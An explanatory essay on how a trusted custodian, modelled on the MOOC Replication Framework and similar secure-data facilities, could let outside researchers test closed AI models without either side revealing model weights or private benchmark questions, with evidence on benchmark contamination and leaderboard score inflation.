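# Testing closed AI models through a custodian: sending code instead of sharing weights or test data

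## The question: secret models, secret tests and outside researchers

In research on confidential data, a custodian is a party that holds material other people may not see, runs their code on it and returns only the results. The MOOC Replication Framework (MORF) did this with student records from massive open online courses. Researchers sent in code, the universities holding the records ran it, and the researchers got back summary results. AI testing has a similar problem, except that both the model and the test may be secret. Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly do not let outsiders copy them, and many people who write tests for those models keep the questions private. The question is whether a custodian could let outside researchers test such a model when its developer and the test's owner do not trust each other.

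A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program that uses them produces good text. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's control. Some developers publish their weights anyway, and a tester can then download the model and run any test in private. Closed models are harder to test because their developers keep the weights secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two reasons for this secrecy. The leading models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and companies and governments worry that a thief would misuse them.

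A test set is the set of questions or tasks used to score a model, usually with answers and grading rules. MATH, a widely used test set, has 5,000 competition problems. Some test owners keep their questions private because the questions themselves are hazardous, such as those about cyberattacks. A more general reason is to prevent contamination, which is a model's exposure to the questions, or close variants of them, before the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, including published questions, and a model trained on a question may recite the answer rather than work it out. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student peeking at the exam paper.

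### What contamination and selection do to a score

Researchers can estimate the size of the effect by contaminating a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a model with 7 billion weights. One was trained further on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on a slightly smaller set that included six benchmarks (standard test sets), each repeated three times. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the contaminated copy 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples the average reached 61.2%, so a few thousand leaked examples produced more than half the improvement that came from using eighty times as many clean examples.

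In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, to measure how the number of copies affected scores. Up to ten copies made little difference, but around 100 copies raised scores to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, because they had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it. The largest model tested had 344 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the biggest commercial models, so the figure of 100 copies probably does not apply to them. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, while extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, and commercial models are both large and trained on a lot of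 fresh text.

Reworded test questions in the training data can also inflate scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of the training text of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. They looked for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and for 76% of a set of competitive programming problems. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these items. The researchers then reworded half the questions in a reasoning benchmark and mixed them into training data at 4 per 10,000 items, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores on the other half of the benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points. Deleting exact copies of a leaked question therefore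 does not undo the leak, and keeping a test private does not protect it if its questions resemble material already on the web.

Evidence from 2024 suggests that this happens in models people use. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 31 models predicted the text of two mathematics benchmarks and of paraphrases of them. About half the models did suspiciously better on the originals. Most of these signs of leakage involved the practice questions that benchmark creators publish for training, which developers are allowed to use. Signs of leaked test questions were rarer.

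*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides evidence that is much harder to explain away. It covers four base models, meaning models before their developers turn them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other test questions, in order and with the reference answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one of them. The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong.

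| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

With this correction, the model in first place drops to last. The correction is harsh, because ERNIE would presumably have solved some of those problems without having seen them. But it also misses any leaked problem that ERNIE did not recite.

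A score can mislead without any leak at all. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If each of $N$ versions gets a noisy score $\hat\beta_k$, then

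$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k],$$

so the best of several scores overstates the quality of the model even when the versions are equally good. The researchers checked this on the live leaderboard by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the duplicate entries are a simple and convincing demonstration. Hiding the questions does nothing about this kind of inflation. It takes a record of every run, including the ones a developer would rather forget.

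### Who takes the risk today

Outsiders who test closed models usually send their questions through the developer's interface (an API), so the test owner bears the risk of a leak. The questions arrive in readable form on the developer's computers, protected by a promise not to log them. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, requires this promise from every developer it tests. It acknowledges in its policy that some leakage is still possible, which is why it calls the question set "semi-private". It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. ARC Prize also keeps a separate set that it never sends through these interfaces, and its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes only that set as "theoretically free from leakage".

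The promise can also conflict with a developer's safety monitoring. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had no-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text, and reviewers who open flagged conversations leave a record. ARC Prize still declined to run its private test on those terms, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now describes a temporary no-retention option for eligible customers, which the company may withdraw. Testing has resumed, and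 ARC Prize's *Results* include scores for the later Claude Fable 5.2, but a test owner in this position depends on terms that the developer sets.

The developer could instead hand the weights to the evaluator. That protects the questions completely, but it puts the developer's most valuable asset on someone else's machines, and developers hardly ever agree to it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark; that kind of access usually goes to the developer's own employees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no case of outside evaluators trying "white-box" access, which lets them inspect a model's internals, on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what the outsiders with the most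 access have received, all of which depended on the developer's goodwill: testing through an interface, some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, versions without the usual refusals, a single staff interview and private assurances from the company.

Developers also test their own models and publish the scores. The weights stay with the company, but nobody outside can check how the test ran, so anyone who relies on the score takes a risk. A test owner who wants a private set included has to give the company the whole set. Even when the developer is completely honest, the choice of setup can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes such a case. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The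 same model had scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official setup, The Decoder reported, though that score is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's because OpenAI ran the public puzzles. ARC Prize had already warned in 2025 that self-reported scores differ too much in their data and prompts for direct comparison. Still, OpenAI had a point about the settings, and ARC Prize's current policy allows both kinds of setup, with separate scores.

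### Two kinds of enclave, two kinds of researcher

Proposals for solving this problem often involve an "enclave", a word with two meanings. A data enclave, such as MORF, is a computing environment where researchers can analyse protected data but cannot take it away. It relies on staff and procedures to keep the data secret, and the staff can usually read the data themselves.

A hardware enclave is a part of a computer that the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read what runs inside. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and that each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. The chip can also sign a report of which software is running, which is called attestation. Users still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not conspire against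 them. Google used a hardware enclave in 2026 to test a Gemini model on outsiders' confidential questions. A data enclave could, and perhaps should, run on such hardware, but people would still have to decide who may submit code and which results may leave.

It also matters who owns the test. In the simpler case, the researcher owns it and lacks only the model, as ARC Prize did with Claude Fable 5. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it using sets of information. Let $P_M$ and $P_E$ be the information that the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and $R_M$ and $R_E$ the information each requires from the other. The problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Information here includes assurances, such as proof that the developer has not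 swapped in a different version of the model.

In the harder case, the researcher is allowed to see neither the weights nor the test set. Suppose a university group wants to know whether closed models' scores on a private benchmark hold up when the instructions are reworded. The group needs permission from two owners instead of one. It also has to write code for questions it has never read, and it cannot examine wrong answers to find out what went wrong. MORF's users faced much the same limits with student records. A facility that serves researchers well in the easier case could be nearly useless in this one.

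### Six conditions for success

A custodian would have to meet six conditions to solve the problem for both kinds of researcher.

1. The weights stay secret. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy.
2. The questions stay secret, from the developer above all, and after the test as well as during it.
3. The stated model and the stated test are what actually ran. Names are not enough: Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked some questions or passed them to a weaker model. On one set of graduate-level science questions its score was 93% when the weaker model filled in and 56% when the testers counted every refusal as a failure.
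4. The released results give neither secret away. Answers can reveal questions, and detailed outputs can reveal things about the model.
5. Researchers can still do useful work. This pulls against the fourth condition, because the safest output is a single number and a single number explains very little.
6. A custodian exists whom both sides accept and who admits outsiders. A facility open only to the developer's chosen partners would leave most researchers where they are now.

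## How the MOOC Replication Framework runs code on data its users cannot see

MORF began as a tool for checking whether published findings about massive open online courses (MOOCs) hold up in other courses. Most of those findings were based on little data. *MORF* (Gardner, Brooks and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey of experiments that tried to predict how students would do, 70% of which used five courses or fewer. Universities had records from hundreds of courses but could rarely share them with outsiders.

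Part of the reason was legal. In the United States, FERPA protects student records and the Common Rule governs research on people. The EU has its own data protection law, GDPR. Many universities interpret these rules strictly. Deleting students' names would not have been enough, because students introduce themselves in discussion forums, and a post that mentions a home state, an employer and a hobby can identify its writer. Hutt, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled outputs, full data*, add that even gender or race can identify a student if few others in the class share it. A university could also delete the forum posts and demographic details, but then nobody could study the forums or check whether a prediction is unfair to some group.

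MORF let researchers run code on the records without viewing or downloading them, an arrangement Gardner and colleagues call "execute-against" access. The term was new in 2018, but they mention earlier systems that ran outsiders' code in the same way on critical-care records and on copyrighted music.

### From if-then rules to containers

In MORF 1.0, researchers submitted each finding as a rule instead of sending code, for example, "if a student posts in the forum more often than average, then the student is likely to earn a certificate." The system reported whether the rule held in a given course and how strong the relationship was. Researchers could use only the attributes and actions that MORF's programmers had already defined, and the only outcome they could study was whether students completed the course. Someone who can submit only such rules has little chance of extracting a student's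 record, but most research questions do not fit the format.

MORF 2.0 let researchers send their own programs in containers. A container holds a program and all the other software it needs, so the program runs the same way on another machine. Containers also helped keep published code from breaking when the software around it changes, a common problem in computational research. Gardner and colleagues cite a survey of 613 computer science papers in which a fifth of the published code failed to build or run.

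By 2018 this version held the complete records of 209 runs of 77 courses that the universities of Michigan and Pennsylvania had offered on Coursera, a large MOOC platform. The records covered 986,420 active students and included 29 million interactions and 1.7 million forum posts. Researchers who sent in containers could use the records only to predict whether a student would drop out, or in which week.

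MORF 2.1, the version Hutt and colleagues describe, runs on Amazon's cloud and accepts other kinds of analysis, as long as the results come out in an approved form. Staff load the records once into a permanent database, whereas each job in version 2.0 had to load raw files into a temporary database and delete it afterwards. The collection started with 98 sessions of 45 Pennsylvania courses. In *MORF*, their post-mortem on the project, Baker and Hutt report that it has since grown to cover over 10 million students.

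Each university runs its own copy of MORF because university leaders and IT departments wanted to control the servers that hold their students' records. A researcher who wants to compare two universities runs the same job at both and combines the results.

### One job from start to finish

In 2015, Fei and Yeung reported that an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, predicted student dropout much better than several other methods, but they had tested it on only one dataset. Gardner, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability*, used version 2.0 of MORF to repeat the comparison on 45 courses.

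A container for such a job has code to turn raw records into features, train a model on the features, and make predictions. Features are numbers that summarise what a student did. This study used seven for each week of a course, including the number of lecture videos viewed and the number of quizzes attempted. The researcher uploads the container to a web address and sends MORF a configuration file that links to the container and to a "controller" script. The published script for this study has five lines.

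| Line of the script | What happens on MORF's servers |
|---|---|
| `extract_session()` | The container runs once for each session. It reads the raw records and writes a table of features with one row per student. |
| `extract_holdout_session()` | The container does the same for the last session of each course, which MORF reserves for testing. |
| `train_course()` | The container receives the features from a course's earlier sessions, with a list of who dropped out, and writes a trained model to a file. |
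| `test_course()` | The container applies the model to the reserved session and writes a prediction for each student. |
| `evaluate_course()` | MORF's own code compares the predictions with what the students did and calculates the scores. |

The last three lines also specify dropout as the outcome to predict. The script contains no details of how the features or the model work, because those are inside the container.

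The container has no network connection while it runs. It reads its input from one folder and must write its output to another, in the exact format that MORF's manual prescribes. If the format is wrong, MORF cancels the job and returns no data. The features, the trained models and the predictions for individual students stay on the servers. The researcher receives an email with one row of scores for each course, labeled with a string of meaningless characters instead of the course's name.

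The manual includes a sample of these results. One row describes a course with 6,114 students, of whom 3,472 apparently dropped out. The model correctly classified 59% of the students, hardly better than the 57% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would drop out.

The sample also wrongly gives the model's "specificity" as 0.89, which would mean that the model correctly identified 89% of the students who stayed. The other scores in the row imply that it identified 128 of 2,642, or 5%. The 0.89 is actually the share of students predicted to stay who did stay (128 of 144). A careful reader can find this error from the neighbouring columns, but researchers who cannot see the data generally have to trust the custodian's scoring code.

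In the 2018 study, the LSTM was one of the worst methods. Its average score was the lowest in weeks four and five, although most differences between methods were not statistically significant. Every method also scored lower than in the original paper. Fei and Yeung had trained and tested their models on students from the same pool, whereas MORF tests each model on a later session of the course, which is how a university would use it to find students who need help. When Gardner and colleagues switched to the original design, the scores rose slightly but consistently. They could not copy every setting of the LSTM, because Fei and Yeung had not recorded them all and no longer had the code. In the follow-up *Modeling and Experimental Design for MOOC Dropout Prediction*, Gardner, Yang and colleagues tried many settings that might have raised the LSTM's scores. Some helped, but none brought the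 scores up to the published level.

In version 2.1 of the MOOC Replication Framework (MORF), the researcher sends a zip file with the code and instructions for building a container, along with a key that identifies the user. MORF puts the job in a queue, builds the container and runs it. The code gets its data from the course database through an intermediary program. MORF passes the code's output through approved functions before emailing the results.

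### The security rules and what they prevent

Hutt and colleagues list nine technical rules for version 2.1. Several protect against the same risk, so the records won't necessarily be exposed if one fails.

- MORF encrypts its connections with users, so nobody can read a job on its way across the internet.
- Users need a personal key to submit a job, which keeps out anonymous users and links every job to a registered person.
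- The server accepts requests only through a gateway that can block particular addresses. An attacker cannot contact the server directly.
- The server cannot open connections to the outside, so a program that took control of it would have trouble sending records away.
- Each job runs in its own container, which can communicate only with the intermediary program for the database. The researcher's code cannot upload what it reads.
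- Users cannot open the course databases themselves, which rules out browsing.
- Nobody can reach the database system from the internet, so an attacker cannot get to the records by going around MORF.
- Jobs can read the databases but not change them. A faulty or malicious job cannot damage records that other researchers rely on.
- When a job fails, the user learns only roughly where it failed, such as while MORF was unzipping the files or in the user's own code. The full error message goes to MORF's staff.

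The last rule exists because error messages often include pieces of the data. If a program reads a name where there should be a number, it may print the name when it stops, and a dishonest researcher could cause such errors on purpose. MORF's staff can pass on the error details after checking that they contain nothing personal.

These rules would achieve little if researchers could choose what goes into the results email. Baker and Hutt point out that a user could then output the whole database, or encode it so that a simple filter would not recognise it. MORF therefore releases only the output of its approved functions, mostly standard measures of prediction accuracy. Researchers may write a new output function, but the MORF team must review it before adding it. Even an approved score can reveal a little about the data behind it, especially to someone who submits many jobs.

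Some of the protection is legal. Researchers must sign a data use agreement with the university that holds the records and show that an ethics board has approved their study. The agreement gives the university some recourse against a researcher who leaks data, though it cannot stop the leak itself.

It is unclear how well the system would withstand a determined attacker. IT professionals had reviewed it by 2022, but Hutt and colleagues were still planning to have security experts and ordinary users try to extract personal information. That much testing may be acceptable for course records, but a company deciding whether to hand over its weights would probably want to see the results of those attempts first.

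### What researchers found with it

In the early work, *Replicating 21 Findings on Student Success in Online Learning* tested published findings about who completes an online course, using data from one edX course with 6,566 registered students. Andres, Baker and colleagues wrote each finding as an if-then rule. They then compared course completion between students the rule applied to and students it did not, correcting for having run 21 tests. Nine findings held. Two had statistically significant results in the opposite direction. For example, starting forum threads more often than average was associated with completing the course, whereas the original study had linked it to dropping out. Only 166 students earned a certificate, so some of the other ten findings may have failed for lack of data.

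A larger study supports that explanation. It used 29 sessions of 17 courses and left out the six findings that depended on a student survey, since most courses had not run one. Of the remaining 15 findings, eight had held in the single course and 12 held in the larger set. Two of the 15 were again significant in the wrong direction.

Claims about prediction methods replicated less well. *Replicating MOOC predictive models at scale* (2018) used 133 sessions of 28 courses to test claims that Xing and colleagues had published in 2016. One was that "stacked" models, which combine the predictions of several simpler models, beat any single model. Hutt and colleagues report that this claim failed to replicate in most cases, and that another claim, about adding separate features for each week, held in only two of nine comparisons.

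MORF has also supported new research, including a study of 1.9 million learners in 81 countries. For each country, researchers trained a model to predict dropout and tested it on data from all the others. The models worked less well on countries whose cultures differed from that of the training country, as measured by a popular scale of national differences.

These results are good evidence that researchers can learn something from data they never see. But in all these studies, the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to calculate, and a table of scores or test statistics was enough to answer the question. The closest equivalent for AI would be running an existing benchmark on a new model. MORF's record is much weaker evidence that researchers could investigate why a model fails, which usually means reading its wrong answers.

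### How MORF's parts match those of a model test

The comparison with AI testing depends on what the custodian keeps secret. If it holds the model's weights, researchers send in tests, and if it holds the test set, developers send in models, much as MORF's users sent in methods for predicting dropout.

| Part of MORF | If the custodian holds the weights | If the custodian holds the test set |
|---|---|---|
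| Student records | The model's weights | The questions and answers |
| Researcher's container | The questions and the code that asks and grades them | The model |
| Public data format | The format of prompts and replies | The format of the questions |
| Sample data for practice | A small public model | A few public questions |
| Approved scores | Approved scores | Approved scores |
| Publication of the container | Would reveal the questions | Would reveal the weights |

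In both cases the container carries the other side's secret, but MORF protects only the records. Its staff can read researchers' code, and version 2.0 published every container that ran without errors so that other researchers could check it and build on it. This was sensible for education research, where the code was not secret. Publishing the container for a private AI test would immediately contaminate the questions, and even the grading code can be sensitive if it shows what counts as a correct answer.

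MORF is most similar to testing a closed model when the researcher owns neither the weights nor the test set, as with the university group that wants to reword a private benchmark's instructions. The custodian would hold both, and the container would hold only the researcher's own code, which could usually be public. But both owners would have to trust the custodian. MORF did not have this problem, because each university was the custodian of its own records.

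MORF's administrators can also read the protected data, because they import the records and manage the database. The universities accept this because the administrators work for them. No such arrangement would suit both sides of an AI test. If the developer's employees ran the enclave, they could read the test questions. The test owner's employees could copy the weights, and independent staff could do both.

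Researchers examining a closed model's internals would also start with less information than MORF's users had. Those users could write code for records they had never seen because Coursera publishes the format of its data, and some had records from their own courses to practise on. Developers of closed models rarely publish how those models are built, so researchers would have to write their code without knowing what the parts are called or how they fit together. Tests that only send prompts and read replies avoid this problem, because developers document how to use their models.

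Finally, MORF relied on its users to be honest. According to the manual, the container receives a file with the true outcomes while it makes predictions for the reserved session. A dishonest researcher could have copied the answers from that file to get a perfect score. Anyone who read the published container could have discovered this, which was a reasonable safeguard for academic work. But an AI developer has much more to gain from a high score, and nobody outside could inspect its container. A custodian for AI tests would have to give the model only the questions and keep the answers in a separate grading step.

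## Why few outsiders used the MOOC Replication Framework

MORF showed that researchers could learn from records they never saw, but almost all of those researchers came from the universities that built it. Ryan Baker and Stephen Hutt, two of its builders, tried to explain why in a 2025 post-mortem in the proceedings of the 15th International Learning Analytics and Knowledge Conference. They recall that talks about MORF regularly excited people at conferences but seldom led them to use it.

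When university participation was at its peak, MORF held the records of over 1.5 million students from Pennsylvania, Michigan and Edinburgh. Michigan and Edinburgh later withdrew, and the post-mortem does not explain why, but the collection kept growing. Several outside groups started projects, but every project that reached publication involved someone with at least an informal link to Pennsylvania or Michigan. MORF's source code was free, but as far as Baker and Hutt know, no other university adopted it.

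Even the published work came from a small group of people. The two replications of published findings and the comparison of countries described earlier are all part of one doctoral dissertation, *Replication In Massive Open Online Course Research Using The Mooc Replication Framework* (Andres-Bray, 2022). Andres-Bray helped build MORF, and Baker supervised the dissertation.

### What got in the way

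Containers were often the first obstacle. The team had chosen them so that researchers could work in any programming language, including Matlab and Stata as well as the more common R and Python, but many users did not know how to build one. Later versions of MORF built the container for them, and the team supplied templates for Python and R with the usual libraries already installed. Users still had to specify what went into the container, and they remained unsure what to write. Baker and Hutt now wonder whether supporting one language well would have been better.

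Users also disliked working on data they could not look at. Analysts normally start by scrolling through a table to see what the columns mean and which values are missing. MORF's team instead offered written descriptions of every table, which some users told them was unacceptable. The team then created synthetic data, made-up records in the same format as the real ones, so that people could write and test code on their own computers. The synthetic data did not help users find which of MORF's many tables mattered for their question, or write the database queries to extract the right records. Baker and Hutt suggest that a tool that builds queries from a short menu might have helped, though it would have ruled out some analyses.

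Users then had to get their code to run, which was hard because MORF hid the details of errors to protect students' data and showed only labels such as "Runtime Error". Testing on synthetic data caught some mistakes early, but errors in database queries or in the container itself appeared only after a job was submitted. New code often has several errors, each hidden until the one before it is fixed. A programmer at an ordinary computer might fix them all in an afternoon. MORF's staff later began passing on details that were safe to share, but each error still meant an email and a wait.

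People whose code worked could still find that none of MORF's approved outputs contained the result they wanted. They could then submit a new output function for review or ask MORF's team to write one. At least one such request led to a publication. The team added epistemic network analysis, which maps connections between ideas in what people say or write, and researchers used it to study how COVID-19 affected participation in a MOOC. But many users found the extra work too much, and some abandoned MORF at this stage.

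Even a much easier system might have had few users, because education researchers can download many open datasets with little effort. MORF had data that those datasets lacked, such as unrestricted forum posts and records of the same student across several courses, but researchers could avoid needing it by choosing a different question. Baker and Hutt suggest that future enclaves pay some researchers to be early users, in the hope that their published code and experience would attract others.

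### The three-way trade-off

Baker and Hutt describe the difficulty as a triangle of privacy, functionality (the range of analyses the system allows) and usability (how easily an ordinary researcher can carry them out). Containers increased functionality and hiding error messages protected privacy, but both made MORF harder to use. The fixed outputs protected privacy by restricting functionality. The team had little room to compromise on privacy because the universities would not have shared their records without strong protection.

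The triangle describes MORF's choices well, but it leaves out money. Paying for more staff to answer questions about errors within ten minutes instead of a day would make the system easier to use without making the records less private.

The post-mortem is fairly weak evidence about why few outsiders used the framework. It is a six-page retrospective by two builders, Baker and Hutt, who relied on informal feedback rather than a survey of the people who gave up. They do not report how many people tried the framework. They tested usability only on their own team and close colleagues, who turned out to be more willing than outsiders to learn the necessary tools. They say they do not know whether better design would have been enough or whether demand was too low. Their report that few outsiders used the framework is more convincing, since builders have little reason to understate the use of their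 own system.

### OpenSAFELY: blind analysis with a lot of help

OpenSAFELY uses nearly the same method as MORF on the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England, and outsiders do use it. Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data, then submit the code to the platform, which runs it on real records they never see. According to the *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* from the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that develops the platform, analysts from 32 organisations were running 181 projects and had published 86 peer-reviewed papers. By spring 2026, OpenSAFELY reported more than 200 projects and more than 100 published outputs, so researchers can evidently do a lot of work on data they cannot see.

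One difference from MORF is the amount of human help. New outside groups usually work with a "co-pilot", an experienced person who supports them through the project. In March 2023, according to the Bennett Institute's *An Update on Our Co-piloting Programme*, 12 co-pilots were supporting 43 projects at 21 organisations. Of the 56 external users then, 24 had worked on more than one project.

OpenSAFELY also handles results differently, letting researchers look at their own output inside a secure server, where they can notice a broken table before requesting its release. The Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023) explains that checkers must take a course and pass an assessment before they review requests. A checker who understands the risks can approve a kind of table or chart that nobody anticipated, whereas a fixed list of allowed formats would exclude it.

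Demand for OpenSAFELY was also much stronger. It gave researchers access to GP records for the whole population during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments urgently needed answers that no open dataset could supply. It is therefore hard to tell how much of its success came from co-pilots rather than the pandemic.

A better test began in February 2026, when researchers became able to apply to study other subjects. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) mentions an online practice system, a service that advises on whether a study is feasible, and 150,000 words of documentation. NHS England, which controls the data, now charges £25,000 per project. The expanded service is a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*.

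### The Census centres: letting vetted people look

The US Census Bureau instead investigates researchers and then lets them work directly with confidential records on people and businesses. The work takes place in secure rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, usually at universities. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) explains that a researcher must submit a proposal, pass a security check and swear an oath of confidentiality. After that, a leak carries the same penalties as it would for a Census employee. The rooms have cameras and a Census employee on site. The data stay on the Bureau's servers, and officials review all results before release. The Miami Herald reports that a centre in Pittsburgh has ten computers in a windowless basement, and that visitors need a badge and an FBI background check.

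The Bureau opened 31 of these centres between 1994 and 2019. Nagaraj and Tranchero measured how access affects research by comparing economists who had a centre at their own institution with those who did not, in a sample of about 10,000 who work with data. The timing of openings depended partly on chance and on a policy of spreading centres around the country, which reduces the risk that the results only reflect centres going to universities with more productive economists. Stanford, for example, had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had a centre nearby. A local opening increased use of the confidential data by 116% to 118% of the sample average, and publications in leading journals by around 18%. Only part of the gain in publications came from economists who used the data themselves; the rest came from others who took up topics and methods from colleagues' work or from papers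 based on the data.

*The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) compared US-based economists' papers that used the Census data with papers that did not.

| Papers published 1991–2019 | Used confidential Census data | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 589 | 90,981 |
| Published in one of the top five journals | 14.6% | 7.7% |
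| Average citations per year | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Had an author who had already published in a top-five journal | 59% | 38% |
| Had an author from a top-ten department | 42% | 35% |

The last two rows suggest that some of the advantage in the rows above comes from who the authors are. But papers that used the data were 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal than other papers by the same author, so the data probably helped too.

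Use remains modest given the importance of the data. The share of papers using the data rose from 0.21% in 1991 to 1.27% in 2019. One administrator said in an interview that an hour's commute is enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. The network also cost over $7 million a year as of 2021, not counting setup or rent for the rooms. The Bureau began offering remote access to some researchers in 2019.

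The Census centres and OpenSAFELY both have many more outside users than MORF, even though the Census centres require an oath and a background check and OpenSAFELY hides the raw data. Strict rules alone do not seem to keep researchers away if the data are valuable and researchers have someone to help them or something to look at. Both examples also suggest that an enclave needs permanent staff and the budget to pay them.

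### SafeInsights, the intended successor

Baker and Hutt expect MORF to merge into SafeInsights, a Rice University project with a $90 million award from the US National Science Foundation. The project's partners include Khan Academy and ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. Each partner keeps its students' records in its own enclave, reviews the researcher's code, runs it and checks the results before releasing them.

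SafeInsights has not yet shown that it can attract outsiders. Its online guides describe a first version as of December 2025, but *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the infrastructure was still under development. The study was meant to demonstrate the kind of analysis SafeInsights could support, and the researchers ran it on open data outside any enclave.

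The plans address several of MORF's problems. SafeInsights' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists simulated data, container templates, weekly office hours and half-hour consultations about whether a study is feasible. According to the project's home page, AI will also help researchers write code and help partners review it. Researchers still have to package their work in containers. SafeInsights says many people learn to do this in a few hours, though MORF's users would probably disagree.

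Delay may be a bigger problem. SafeInsights' *Post-hoc/Secondary Analysis Study Lifecycle* allows two to four weeks for reviewing a proposal, two to six weeks for writing and testing the code, and one or two weeks for checking the output. The analysis itself takes minutes to hours. A researcher who finds a mistake in the results may have to repeat part of that cycle.

### Which problems would return in model testing

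Containers would probably be a minor problem for an AI custodian. People who evaluate language models usually write software, and coding assistants can now do much of the packaging. A biologist with a set of hazardous questions might still need help, but a template that requires only the questions and grading rules could be enough.

Demand for an enclave is harder to predict. MORF's potential users turned to datasets they could download, but no downloadable dataset or open model can show what a particular closed model does. Many researchers can still avoid the enclave by using the developer's ordinary interface, which gives them full replies and error messages straight away. An enclave would mainly attract test owners who will not send their questions through that interface, and researchers who want to examine the model's internals. These groups may be small, but like the economists at the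 Census centres, they have a good reason to put up with inconvenience.

A test owner knows the questions, so being unable to see the data would matter less to them than to the university group that wants to reword someone else's private benchmark. Practising on public questions might not prepare that group well.

Outside researchers had similar trouble in a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how three teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations with its model Claude without reading them. The teams wrote questions, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for. Claude answered these for every conversation, and the teams received only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong categories, and nobody could check by reading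 them. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams could not, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but its users tend to be more casual and creative than Claude's, so some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on the Claude conversations. The teams still produced findings, and Anthropic judged the pilot a promising start, though slow and labour-intensive.

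The same danger exists in debugging a model test. Trying the program on a small open model first can reveal most mistakes that would make it crash, but not how the closed model will phrase its answers. Suppose the grading code looks for a letter from A to D, and the closed model writes out the correct answer in words. The program finishes normally, marks the answer wrong and reports a low score. MORF's users at least knew when their code had failed. A custodian could reduce this risk by also releasing the number of refusals and of replies the grader could not interpret. These counts reveal little about the questions.

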